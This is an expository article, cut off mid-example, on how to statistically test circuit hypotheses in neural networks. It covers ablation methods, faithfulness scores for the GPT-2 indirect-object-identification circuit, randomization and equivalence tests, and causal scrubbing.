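# The statistical validity of resampling-based tests of neural circuit hypotheses

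## Background: circuits, ablation and randomization tests

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of machine learning, try to explain a trained neural network's behaviour in terms of its internal parts. Much of their work concerns circuits. A circuit is a small subset of a network's parts, and the connections between them, that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. To test such a claim, researchers usually overwrite the internal values of some parts while the network runs, often with values recorded on a different input, and check whether the behaviour persists.

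Checks of this kind resemble statistical hypothesis tests, and researchers often draw the sort of conclusion from them that a hypothesis test would support, though the checks may not justify it. Statisticians have studied tests that compare a result with randomly rearranged or redrawn data since the 1930s, and they know fairly precisely when such tests keep their nominal error rates. Interpretability researchers have reason to use that knowledge. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects cases where interpretability methods, including circuit discovery, produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are random. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard brain-imaging analysis appeared to show a dead salmon responding to photographs of people.

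### A network as a graph

GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, is the recurring example in this literature. It reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. A higher logit means a higher predicted probability that the token comes next. The model has 12 layers. Each layer has 12 attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another, and an MLP, a block of neurons that processes each position separately. Every head and every MLP reads from a running sum of vectors, called the residual stream, and adds its output to that sum.

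This structure can be drawn as a graph. A component is any part that a researcher can overwrite: a neuron, an attention head, a layer, a learned feature, or an edge, which is the route from one component's output to another's input. A component's activation is the value it takes on a given input. Because all components read from the same running sum, an edge can connect a head to any later layer, not only the next one, so the graph is large even for a small model. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) count about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small when the components are heads and MLPs.

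Researchers have studied indirect object identification (IOI) more than any other behaviour in this model. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) generated such prompts from 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. They scored the model by its logit difference, which is the logit of the right name (Mary, the indirect object) minus the logit of the wrong one (John, the subject). Over 100,000 prompts, the average difference was 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. On a single prompt, a difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) also uses this task, because success is easy to score from a single token and the prompts vary in controlled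 ways.

Wang and colleagues claimed that a circuit of 26 attention heads performs most of this computation. Some heads detect that a name has occurred twice. Others pass that signal to the end of the sentence, where it turns attention away from the repeated name. A last group, the name mover heads, copies the remaining name. The circuit makes up 1.1% of the model's pairs of head and token position, so the claim implies that nearly everything else should be unnecessary for this task.

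### Ways to ablate a component

Ablation means replacing a component's activation during a run in order to remove the information it carries. The methods differ in the replacement.

In zero ablation, the simplest method, the researcher runs the network on the sentence about Mary and John with the chosen head's output set to zero. But zero has no special meaning inside a network, and later components may rely on the head's usual output as a constant offset. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results.

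They used mean ablation instead, which sets the head's output to its average over a reference set of sentences. Their reference sentences had three different names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". An average over ordinary IOI sentences would have kept the information that a name is repeated, because every one of those sentences repeats a name.

Resample ablation replaces a head's activation with the activation that the same head had on another input, called the donor input. For example, a researcher might run the network on "When Tom and Lisa went to the school, Lisa gave a ring to", store the head's activation, and insert it into the run about Mary and John. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, define the method with a donor drawn independently of the original input, so the replacement carries no information about that input.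 Many researchers instead build the donor by changing only the names in the original sentence, which leaves the two inputs related. Causal scrubbing, a procedure for checking a whole circuit hypothesis at once, also uses resample ablation.

Symmetric token replacement makes a related donor by swapping a key token for a similar one of the same length. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) applies it to IOI by changing the second "John" to "Mary". The donor then reads "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", and its correct answer is "John". The choice of donor changes the scale of the outcome. If a researcher replaced every activation with this donor's, the network would compute the donor's answer, and the original logit difference would flip from roughly 3.56 to roughly −3.56. With a donor sentence that used the names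 Alice, Bob and Charlie, the difference would fall to near zero, because neither Mary nor John appears in that sentence.

The donor also determines what the ablation can detect. Replacing an activation reveals only components that respond to the difference between the two inputs (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). In the IOI circuit, for example, Wang and colleagues overwrote the heads that detect repetition with activations from sentences where the repeated name stood in a different place. The resulting drop in logit difference was at least 88% of the drop from overwriting the heads that receive the signal. Donors with different names in the same places produced less than 8% of that drop. A researcher who had tried only the second kind of donor could have concluded that these heads hardly matter.

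The damage from an ablation also depends heavily on the replacement value. Li and Janson searched for the constant replacement for a component that least harms the model's predictions. For the median head or MLP on IOI, this constant did 11.1% as much harm as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resample ablation. The constant also carries no information about the input, so losing that information cannot explain the extra harm from the other ablations. Li and Janson attribute the extra harm to replacements that insert misleading information or conflict with what the rest of the network is computing.

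An ablation can also understate a component's importance. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name mover heads together, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads, normally inactive in this role, began to copy the name. A small effect is therefore weak evidence that a component was unused. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend both inserting donor activations into a normal run, which shows which components are necessary to keep the behaviour, and inserting normal activations into a donor run, which shows which are sufficient to restore it. When two components back each other up, only the second experiment reveals their roles.

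### Faithfulness

To evaluate a circuit as a whole, researchers ablate everything outside it and compare what is left with the full model. Faithfulness is the closeness of the match. Let F(M) be the full model's average logit difference over the IOI prompts, and F(C) the average when only the circuit C keeps its own activations. One common formula is the share of the logit difference that the circuit recovers:

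faithfulness = F(C) / F(M)

Wang and colleagues found a gap of 0.46 between the two averages for the 26-head circuit. F(C) is then 3.10, so the faithfulness is 3.10/3.56, or 87%.

Other papers define faithfulness differently. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) treats it as a distance, so lower is better. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate circuits, observes that researchers often define faithfulness ad hoc, and uses a ratio that equals 1 when the circuit and the model have the same logit difference. A ratio of 0 is the score of an empty circuit, the network with every component ablated, as *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) explains. *MIB* combines the ratios for circuits of many sizes into a single number, as does *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025).

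The 87% figure depends heavily on how it is calculated. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) scored the same circuit again with small changes of method. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation. Ablating edges instead of whole heads gave higher scores, and in the version that best matched the original claim the median was well over 100%. Averaging each prompt's percentage also gave a much higher figure than dividing the circuit's average logit difference by the full model's. The circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts, where scores varied widely. A few scores were in the tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model's logit difference on a prompt is close to zero.

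### What a randomization test does

A randomization test measures how often random rearrangements of the data would produce a result at least as extreme as the observed one. *Randomization Inference* (Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh, 2024) introduces it with the statistician Ronald Fisher's 1935 experiment. A colleague claimed to be able to taste whether the milk or the tea was poured first. Fisher prepared eight cups, four of each kind, and presented them in random order. There are 70 ways to choose which four cups had milk first, so a person who cannot taste the difference has a 1 in 70 chance of getting every cup right.

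The test statistic is the number that summarises the result, here the count of correct cups. The null hypothesis is the statement we assume is true and try to refute, here that the colleague cannot tell the difference. The reference distribution is the spread of values the statistic would take under the null hypothesis, here across the 70 splits. The p-value is the probability of a statistic at least as large as the observed one, if the null hypothesis and all the test's other assumptions hold. For a perfect score, it is 1/70, or about 0.014.

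The same method works on circuit data. Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit recovers more of the logit difference when the subject comes first ("When John and Mary went to the store, John gave…") than when it comes second. Suppose a tester checks this by measuring the recovery percentage on each of 40 independently drawn prompts, 20 in each order. The statistic is the average percentage for subject-first prompts minus the average for the others. The null hypothesis is that name order makes no difference, so all 40 percentages come from the same distribution. They are then exchangeable, which means that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. The tester can shuffle the labels "first" and "second" among the 40 percentages and recompute the statistic, because under the null hypothesis the shuffled data have the same distribution as the real data.

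There are about 138 billion ways to assign the labels, so the tester draws a random sample of B shuffles and computes

p = (1 + number of null statistics at least as large as the observed one) / (B + 1)

where the null statistics are the ones from the shuffled data. Take B = 99, and let 2 of the 99 shuffles give a difference at least as large as the real one. Then p = (1 + 2)/100 = 0.03.

The added 1 counts the observed statistic. Under the null hypothesis, the real labelling is one more draw from the same pool as the random ones, so the 100 values are exchangeable. If there are no ties, the real value is equally likely to take any rank from 1st to 100th. The formula gives 0.05 or less exactly when the real value is in the top five, which happens with probability 5/100. Ties can only make the test more conservative.

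Without the 1, the formula returns zero whenever the real statistic exceeds all 99 shuffled ones, which happens once in 100 tests under the null hypothesis. With B = 99 and a threshold of 0.05, omitting the 1 makes no difference, since both versions reject in the same cases. At a threshold of 0.001, the uncorrected version rejects a true null hypothesis ten times too often. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) gives the example of 30,000 genes tested with 1,000 shuffles each. About 30 genes get a p-value of exactly zero even if none has any effect, and no later correction for the number of tests can remove them. Similarly, testing each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads with B = 99 would be expected to produce one or two zeros even if no head had any effect.

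Hemerik and Goeman (2014), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, prove that a permutation test is valid when the full set of allowed shuffles forms a group, which means that undoing a shuffle, or performing two in a row, always gives another shuffle in the set. Some researchers had used only "balanced" shuffles, in which each relabelled group takes half its members from each original group. Such tests reject true null hypotheses too often, because the real labelling is not balanced and so does not belong to the set it is compared with.

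### Errors, power and where exchangeability comes from

Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a Type I error, and failing to reject a false one is a Type II error. The tester limits the probability of a Type I error by fixing a threshold in advance, often 0.05, and rejecting only when p is at or below it. Power is the probability of rejecting a false null hypothesis. It grows with the amount of data and the size of the effect, and it also depends on the choice of statistic and the number of shuffles, B. With 99 shuffles, p cannot fall below 0.01, so a test with a threshold of 0.001 has no power.

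Randomization tests are attractive because they control Type I errors for any statistic and any sample size, with no assumption about the shape of the data. This guarantee depends entirely on the invariance under shuffling. Ritzwoller and colleagues warn that it covers the null hypothesis that creates this invariance and does not automatically extend to a weaker one. If the tester in the example wanted to know only whether the two averages are equal, a difference in spread between the groups could produce too many rejections.

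Exchangeability can be assumed, or it can come from the experimenter's randomization. Zhang and Zhao (2022), in *What is a randomization test?*, would reserve the name "randomization test" for the second case. They reanalyse an Australian trial in which six hospital wards lost their weekend health services one at a time in random order. Shuffling that order gave a p-value of 0.083 for the simple difference in patients' length of stay. Shuffling patients among wards gave a p-value that rounds to zero. The wards had different specialties, so their patients were not exchangeable, and the tiny p-value may reflect that difference instead of any effect of the service cut.

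*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) stresses that a small p-value means the data fit badly with the whole set of assumptions behind the test, but does not identify which assumption is false. It is also not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. A large p-value does not prove the null hypothesis, because a test with little power will usually return one even when the null hypothesis is false.

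### Two meanings of "resampling"

In resample ablation, the tester takes an activation from a donor run, inserts it into another run, and scores the altered network. In a randomization test, the tester redraws or reshuffles data to get a reference distribution, which shows how a statistic varies when the null hypothesis is true. Interpretability researchers use "resampling" for the first procedure, while statisticians use it for several procedures of the second kind. The shared name can give the impression that a tester who has done one has also done the other.

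Ablation is most easily mistaken for a randomization test when a tester ablates one head with 99 different donors and obtains 99 logit differences. The formula for p is valid here only if the score of the intact run is exchangeable with the 99 ablated scores under the null hypothesis, and ablation does not ensure that. All activations in the intact run come from one sentence, while each ablated run mixes activations from two. If the network reacts to the mixture itself, the intact score can differ markedly from the other 99 even though the head contributes nothing to the task.

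A single faithfulness score is even further from being a test. Shi and colleagues list what a test needs: a quantity of interest, a reference distribution to compare it with, a null hypothesis relating the two, a statistic whose behaviour under that hypothesis is known, and a rule for rejecting the hypothesis. The 87% score provides only the first. Wang and colleagues also built a simpler circuit that left out the backup heads and the heads that make the right answer less likely. Its average logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, compared with a gap of 0.46 for the circuit they proposed, but further knockouts easily showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete. Without a reference distribution, nobody can tell how often a wrong circuit would score 87% or better.

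## Stating the claim: what is random and what the null hypothesis says

A circuit test has a reference distribution only if something in the experiment varies by chance. The network's computation doesn't vary, because the prompt and the intervention determine every activation and logit, as Asiaee (2026) points out in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*. If a tester runs GPT-2 small twice on the sentence about Mary and John, overwriting the same head with the same donor activation, the logit difference is the same both times. The chance must therefore come from a random choice that the tester makes outside the network, and the p-value concerns only the population from which that choice is drawn.

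### Four sources of randomness

Testers can draw the prompts, the donor inputs, a set of comparison circuits or the network's weights.

| Drawn at random | Held fixed | Population that the p-value concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Network, circuit, ablation rule | All prompts that the same generator could produce |
| Donor inputs | Network, circuit, prompts | All donors that the same rule could pick for these prompts |
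| Comparison circuits | Network, prompts, ablation rule | All circuits that the same random procedure could build in this network |
| Network weights | Architecture, prompts, method of analysis | All networks that the same randomization of the weights could produce |

Sampling more from one of these populations does not support conclusions about another. Suppose a tester compares a circuit with 10,000 random circuits on the same 20 prompts. The p-value can be tiny, which means that few random circuits do as well on those 20 prompts. Adding more random circuits does not show that the same is true of other prompts.

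Even a test that samples prompts may cover less than it seems to. A thousand IOI prompts generated from Wang and colleagues' 15 templates are a thousand draws from the sentences those templates can produce, but they include only 15 ways of phrasing the task in English. For a claim about the task in general, the variation between templates matters most, and adding names and places reveals little of it. Treating the thousand prompts as independent evidence for the general claim repeats the error of shuffling patients among hospital wards.

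The choice of interventions also defines the claim. In one of Asiaee's examples, the tester checks a simplified model of a network by swapping each of its variables independently with probability p. At p = 0.1 most variables keep their values, so the test is mild. At p = 0.5 the test is severe. A simplified model may do well at one setting and badly at the other. Asiaee therefore asks testers to declare two distributions in advance, one for inputs and one for interventions. The average score over both is the estimand, the population quantity that the reported number estimates.

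Randomizing a network's weights tests yet another null hypothesis. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes an experiment with probes, simple classifiers that try to read a property off a network's activations. The researchers trained probes for the sentiment of film reviews on BERT, a language model from 2018, and on 100 copies of it with random weights. The probes on the trained network beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them from the probes on random networks at any layer. With probes for parts of speech, the test could distinguish the trained network from the random ones only at the middle layers. Much of the information is already in the input words and survives a pass through random layers, so a probe's accuracy can be significantly better than guessing without being significantly better than the accuracy of probes on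 random networks.

Some studies vary more than one thing. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) restores a behaviour by copying activations from a matched donor prompt, and runs two controls. One takes the activations from a prompt with the same rule but different random tokens. The other patches an equal number of random heads outside the circuit. The effect must exceed the effects in both controls before the researchers attribute it to the circuit, because either control alone would leave open whether the donor's content or the choice of heads mattered.

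### Strict and average null hypotheses

The strictest null hypothesis about an ablation is that no permitted swap ever changes the output. Suppose a researcher claims that a certain head ignores the place a sentence mentions. The tester may then take a sentence containing "store" and replace the head's activation with the one it produces when "store" is changed to "school". The output should stay the same, as it should for any other sentence and place. One run with a different output refutes this hypothesis, so the tester needs no p-value.

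Statisticians draw a similar distinction for experiments on people. Ding (2014), in *A Paradox From Randomization-Based Causal Inference*, contrasts Fisher's null, that the treatment has no effect on any individual, with Neyman's null, that its average effect is zero. In a drug trial each patient receives either the drug or the placebo, so one of the two outcomes is always missing. *Randomization Tests for Weak Null Hypotheses in Randomized Experiments* (2018) calls a null hypothesis sharp if, together with the data, it determines all the missing outcomes. Fisher's null is sharp, so a statistician can recompute the statistic for every reshuffling of the treatments. A circuit tester can run the same prompt with and without the ablation, so no outcome need be missing and the effect on each prompt can be observed directly.

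Observation usually refutes the strict null, because components share one residual stream and almost any swap will change the logits at least slightly. A tester can instead use a coarser output and claim that no permitted swap changes which of the two names has the higher logit. If 1,000 randomly drawn swaps produce no such change, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of all permitted swaps would. The tester can also bound the size of the effect, for instance by claiming that no swap lowers the logit difference by more than 0.5. *Beyond the Sharp Null* (2017) shows that many randomization tests remain valid for bounded null hypotheses of this kind, though a single swap that exceeds the bound still refutes them.

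An average null hypothesis concerns the mean change over a population of prompts and donors, so it allows exceptions on individual prompts, and these can cancel. For example, a swap that raises the logit difference by 2 on half the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the rest has an average effect of zero. In the IOI circuit, a good average also hid poor matches on individual prompts. Averaging the absolute change prevents the cancellation.

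Ding shows that standard tests often reject Neyman's null of zero average effect when the randomization test, on the same data, does not reject Fisher's null, even though Fisher's null implies Neyman's. The tests differ in power, so a large p-value from a shuffling test is poor support for the claim that an average effect is zero. Ritzwoller and colleagues describe a statistic that makes one shuffling test suitable for both hypotheses, the difference in means divided by its estimated standard error. The test is then exact for Fisher's null at any sample size and approximately valid for Neyman's null in large samples.

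### Why an average null hypothesis needs a tolerance

Suppose a circuit's average logit difference is 3.51, against 3.56 for the full model, which makes it 98.6% faithful. Let the gap between model and circuit vary from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 1.5 (an invented figure). The usual test of "the average gap is zero" divides the observed gap by its standard error:

z = gap × √n / standard deviation

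If the sample reproduces the true gap of 0.05, then 1,000 prompts give z = 1.05 and a p-value of 0.29. With 10,000 prompts, z = 3.3 and p is about 0.001. With 100,000 prompts, z is above 10.

The circuit is the same in all three cases. Since z grows with the square root of n, any nonzero gap becomes significant once the tester runs enough prompts, and a circuit that leaves out most of a network will almost never have a gap of exactly zero. The result of a test without a tolerance therefore depends mainly on how many prompts the tester runs. The remedy is to state in advance how large a gap would matter.

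### Which side has to prove its case

Suppose the null hypothesis is that the circuit and the model are equally good, meaning that each scores higher than the other on half of all prompts. The sign test counts the tested prompts on which the circuit scores lower, and rejects the null hypothesis if that count is too far from half. If the circuit is in fact worse than the model on 60% of all prompts, a test with few prompts will often fail to reject the null hypothesis, and this error favours the circuit.

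With 50 prompts, a two-sided sign test at the 5% level rejects if the count is at most 17 or at least 33. This circuit's count reaches 33 or more only 24% of the time, so the circuit passes about three times in four. With 500 prompts, the limits are 227 and 273, and the circuit passes 0.6% of the time. A researcher can therefore make a circuit more likely to pass by using fewer prompts.

Shi and colleagues test equivalence in this direction. They acknowledge that the hoped-for result is to retain the null hypothesis, and that they did not study the test's Type II errors. Their null hypothesis includes a tolerance of ten percentage points either way, which makes the test more lenient. A circuit that is worse on just under 60% of prompts passes at least 95% of the time, whatever the number of prompts.

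The solution is an equivalence test, which swaps the null and alternative hypotheses. The null hypothesis is now that circuit and model differ by at least the tolerance, and the circuit passes only if the test rejects it. For the sign test with the same ten-point tolerance, this means rejecting both "worse on 60% or more" and "worse on 40% or less", each at the 5% level. The table gives the chance that a circuit passes in each version of the test.

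| Circuit is truly worse on | Prompts | Passes if equality is the null | Passes if a difference is the null |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of prompts | 50 | 97% | 0% |
| 50% of prompts | 500 | 96% | 99.5% |
| 60% of prompts | 50 | 76% | 0% |
| 60% of prompts | 500 | 0.6% | 5% |

With 50 prompts, no count can pass the equivalence test, because ruling out 60% requires a count of 23 or less and ruling out 40% requires 27 or more. This is the right outcome, since 50 prompts are too few to establish equivalence this precisely. With 500 prompts, any count from 219 to 281 passes.

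### Two one-sided tests

The sign test ignores the size of the gap, so a circuit that is far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the other half would count as equivalent. Most equivalence tests concern a mean instead. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains the standard procedure for psychologists, two one-sided tests. Let μ be the true average gap and Δ the margin, the smallest gap that would matter. The tester sets up two null hypotheses,

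μ ≤ −Δ and μ ≥ Δ,

and declares equivalence only after rejecting both. Each test can use the full 5% level without correction. The true gap can lie beyond only one of the two bounds, so a false declaration requires a false rejection of that one hypothesis. The procedure gives the same answer as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for μ lies wholly between −Δ and Δ.

Wang and colleagues' circuit had an average gap of 0.46. With the invented standard deviation of 1.5 and 1,000 prompts, the 90% confidence interval runs from 0.38 to 0.54. The circuit fails if the tester allows a gap of up to 10% of the model's logit difference, a margin of 0.36. It passes if the tester allows 20%, a margin of 0.71, although its gap is also clearly different from zero. Lakens stresses that an effect can be both significant and equivalent in this way. It can also be neither if the interval is wide enough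 to include both zero and one of the bounds, in which case the tester needs more data.

Narrow margins require large samples. By Lakens's figures, a paired comparison with a margin of half a standard deviation needs about 35 pairs for 80% power when the true gap is zero, and one with a margin of a tenth of a standard deviation needs about 860. Psychologists often cannot recruit that many participants, but a circuit tester can easily run that many prompts.

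Some scores need only a lower bound. Asiaee measures fidelity, which cannot exceed 1, as one minus the average disagreement between explanation and network. To certify a fidelity of at least 0.9, the tester runs interventions until the lower confidence limit passes 0.9, using intervals that allow for repeated checking. An explanation is therefore not certified if its fidelity remains too uncertain. The share of the logit difference that a circuit recovers also needs an upper bound, because it can exceed 100% and a one-sided test of "at least 80%" would pass a circuit that recovers 200%.

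### Justifying the margin

The verdict on the IOI circuit changed with the margin, and the data can't determine whether 10% or 20% is right. *Making 'null effects' informative* explains that no procedure can demonstrate a difference of exactly zero, so researchers have to choose a margin. Medical researchers can sometimes look for outside evidence to guide that choice. On a 100-millimetre scale for back pain, they treat 9 millimetres as the smallest important difference because patients begin to report feeling "slightly better" rather than "equal" at that point. Circuit researchers have no agreed equivalent for logit differences.

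Campbell and Gustafson (2018) explain in *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* that too small a margin leaves the test with little power, while too large a margin makes a finding of equivalence meaningless. When theory doesn't indicate a margin, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that a researcher has the resources to detect. That rule suits a laboratory with 100 participants per group but works badly for networks, because a tester who can run 100,000 prompts would get a margin of about 0.014 in the IOI example, or 0.4% of the model's logit difference, and would again reject nearly every circuit.

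The circuit's intended use is a better basis for deciding how large a gap matters. If engineers want to predict which name the model will choose, a gap matters when it is large enough to reverse the choice. If they want to monitor the circuit in place of the whole model, they need to know how much behaviour they can tolerate missing.

*Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (Koobs and Koning, 2026) proposes replacing the fixed margin with the smallest margin that the data support at a preset confidence level. For the IOI example, the report would be "the gap is below 0.54, with 95% confidence". Campbell and Gustafson object that a test at this margin succeeds by construction, so it is not a test in the formal sense. Koobs and Koning accept that their method gives no guarantee about a test at the chosen margin, but argue that the bound is more useful to someone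 with a decision to make. A reader who can tolerate a gap of 0.7 can conclude that the circuit is good enough, while one who can tolerate only 0.3 cannot conclude this from the data. Reporting the bound seems the better default for circuits, because different readers want them for different purposes. The tester must fix the confidence level beforehand, since picking the most attractive bound from several levels breaks the ordinary guarantee. Koobs and Koning construct a separate kind of bound for that case.

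### Matching the null hypothesis to the claim

A tester can choose the right population, direction and margin and still test a different claim from the one in the paper's abstract. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compared what interpretability methods can establish with what researchers write about the results. Of the claims they examined in 50 papers, 53.5% allowed a stronger causal reading than the method supports. In a common case, a patching experiment shows that changing some heads changes the output on average, and the researchers then call those heads "the circuit" for the behaviour. The percentage is a rough estimate because language models did the coding, a hedge such as "may encode" did not lower a claim's grade, and excluding purely conventional phrases reduces the share to 47%.

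In a separate paper, *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) similarly object that researchers treat a good faithfulness score as establishing the mechanism without stating the assumptions that would link the two. For patching, one such assumption is that the intervention does not activate a parallel pathway that is normally inactive. None of the ten papers in their main audit had a section on such assumptions. A second audit of 30 papers found the same, but its coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, so it is weak evidence about what the papers contain.

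An example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows why sufficiency, necessity and minimality need separate tests. The input X is 0 or 1, components A and B each copy X, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. Under zero ablation, the circuit containing only A is sufficient, because the output still equals X when B is set to 0. It is not necessary, because the output also equals X when A is set to 0 and B is left intact. The circuit containing both A and B is sufficient and necessary, but it is not minimal, because either component can be removed without changing the output.

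| Claim | Intervention | Null hypothesis to reject |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency: the circuit alone reproduces the behaviour | Ablate everything outside the circuit | The average gap from the full model is at least the margin, in either direction |
| Necessity: the model needs the circuit | Ablate the circuit | The average loss of performance is no more than a stated amount |
| Minimality: the circuit has no spare parts | Ablate each component of the circuit in turn, with everything outside already ablated | For at least one component, the average change is no more than a stated amount |
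| Encoding: a component carries a named feature, and the network uses it there | Swap the component's activation between inputs that differ in the feature, and between inputs that share it | Swaps that change the feature have a negligible effect, or swaps that preserve it have a substantial one |

Recent experiments find that sufficiency and necessity can differ in real networks. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) studies why Pythia-1B, a small language model, copies misleading labels from the examples in its prompt. Inserting activations from a prompt with correct labels shifted the model towards the right answer on 99.7% of items. Four attention heads accounted for most of the effect, but no single head was necessary.

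Researchers also disagree about what necessity means. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls a circuit necessary if removing it degrades the behaviour, which is a claim about an average. Joshi and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which the output on a given input would have been different without the circuit. They consider this much harder to establish, because one has to specify what stays the same when the circuit is gone. For any one ablation, though, the tester can rerun the same input and see whether the output changes. It is still unclear which ablation represents the circuit's absence, because backup heads may respond to the ablation itself.

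Minimality is the most demanding claim in the table. To reject "at least one component is spare", the tester has to reject the hypothesis that the component is spare for every component in the circuit. As with the two one-sided tests, the 5% level needs no correction, but requiring every test to reject lowers the power. If each of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit really matters and each test has 80% power, the chance that all 26 tests reject is 0.3%, assuming the results are independent. Shi and colleagues' minimality test reverses the null to say that the component matters, so a circuit passes when the test fails to find a spare component.

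Claiming that one circuit is better than another goes beyond claiming that each is sufficient. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares known circuits with altered versions of the same size. For IOI, the faithfulness score ranked the known circuit and an altered one wrongly in 33.9% of comparisons under mean ablation and 3.9% under zero ablation, judged by how well each circuit reproduced the model's behaviour on new data. Two circuits can both pass a sufficiency test without their scores showing which is better, so a researcher who claims an improvement has to test the difference directly.

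The claim that a component "encodes" a feature can mean several things. A probe can show that the feature is readable from the component even if the network doesn't use it. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) separately measures whether a head's output represents a pattern, whether restoring the head should help the model answer correctly, and whether removing such heads changes what the model does. Wang and colleagues compared two kinds of donor for the heads that detect repetition. Their comparison is close to the encoding test in the table, and it supports the claim that these heads carry the position of the repeated name rather than the name itself.

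*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) warns that an intervention such as a swap may change the output without revealing how the unmodified network computes it. Suppose one part of an activation tracks the feature but has no effect downstream, while another part can change the output but is inactive on ordinary inputs. Changing both together makes it look as if the network uses the feature there, and the tester discovers the error only by changing each part separately. Naming the feature correctly is a separate problem. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) tests a null hypothesis under which the labels within matched pairs of prompts are exchangeable, and states that rejecting it does not show that the selected heads are minimal or unique, or that the researchers have interpreted the response correctly.

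## Causal scrubbing read as a hypothesis test

If a component encodes a feature, swapping its activation between inputs that share the feature should have little effect. In 2022, *Causal Scrubbing*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, extended this idea from one component to a complete explanation of a network. The researcher writes down an explanation, makes every swap that should be harmless if the explanation is right, and measures how much worse the network performs. All the swaps are made in the same run, so the result is one number for the whole explanation. This procedure is closer to a hypothesis test than a faithfulness score is, because the swaps follow mechanically from a stated hypothesis, but it still lacks several parts of a test.

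### The procedure

A hypothesis has three parts: a graph of the network, a graph of interpretable variables, and a map from each variable to the component that is supposed to represent it. In Redwood Research's example, the input is a list of three numbers. Under the hypothesis, component A represents whether the first number is above 3, component B represents whether the second is, and component D, which reads from both, represents whether at least one is. Component C also feeds D, but no variable maps to it, so the hypothesis implies that C doesn't matter.

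The researcher then unrolls the network into a tree in which each path from input to output has its own copy of the input. If all the copies are identical, the tree computes the same thing as the network. Giving different inputs to different branches is the same as swapping activations.

The tester chooses those inputs by working backwards from the output:

1. Draw a reference input at random from the dataset. The run will be scored against this input's correct answer.
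2. For each component that feeds the output and has a variable mapped to it, draw a donor at random from the inputs that agree with the reference on that variable.
3. Treat each donor as the new reference for the components one step further back, and repeat until the tree reaches its inputs.
4. Where a component also reads from parts of the network that have no variable, draw one donor from the whole dataset and use it for all of those parts.
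5. Run the tree, record the loss (a number that is higher when the output is worse), and average over many repetitions.

If A's current reference is (5, 6, 7), then (8, 0, 4) is a permitted donor because both lists start with a number above 3. A donor has to agree only with the current reference, which may differ from the original one. Suppose the original reference is (5, 1, 7). D's donor must contain a number above 3 in one of the first two places, so it could be (2, 9, 4). That list then becomes A's current reference, so A's donor must start with a number that is 3 or below, even though the original reference starts with a 5. This is allowed because, under the hypothesis, only D's answer reaches the output.

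An earlier and longer draft by the same team, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, proves that this procedure gives the most random assignment of inputs that still preserves, for every variable in the hypothesis, the joint distribution of the variables feeding it. The scrub therefore breaks every dependence that the researcher left out. (Choosing donors that match on a variable is a form of conditional resampling, which has assumptions of its own.)

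### The fraction of loss recovered

Causal scrubbing scales the scrubbed loss against two reference losses. L_model is the loss of the intact network, and L_random is its loss when the correct answers are shuffled among the inputs.

fraction recovered = (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_model)

A scrub that leaves the loss unchanged scores 100%, and one that raises the loss as much as shuffling the answers does scores 0%. Scores can fall outside this range. Chan and colleagues call the percentage an arithmetic aid for comparing losses and say it has little meaning as a fraction.

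A small network shows how the calculation works. Its input is three bits, x, y and z, and all eight possible inputs are equally common. Component A outputs x. Component B outputs 1 if y and z are both 1, and 0 otherwise. The network adds the two outputs, and this sum is always the correct answer. The loss is the squared error, so L_model is 0. The correct answer is 0 for three inputs, 1 for four and 2 for one, so its variance is 7/16. Shuffling the answers gives an expected squared error of twice the variance, so L_random is 7/8, or 0.875.

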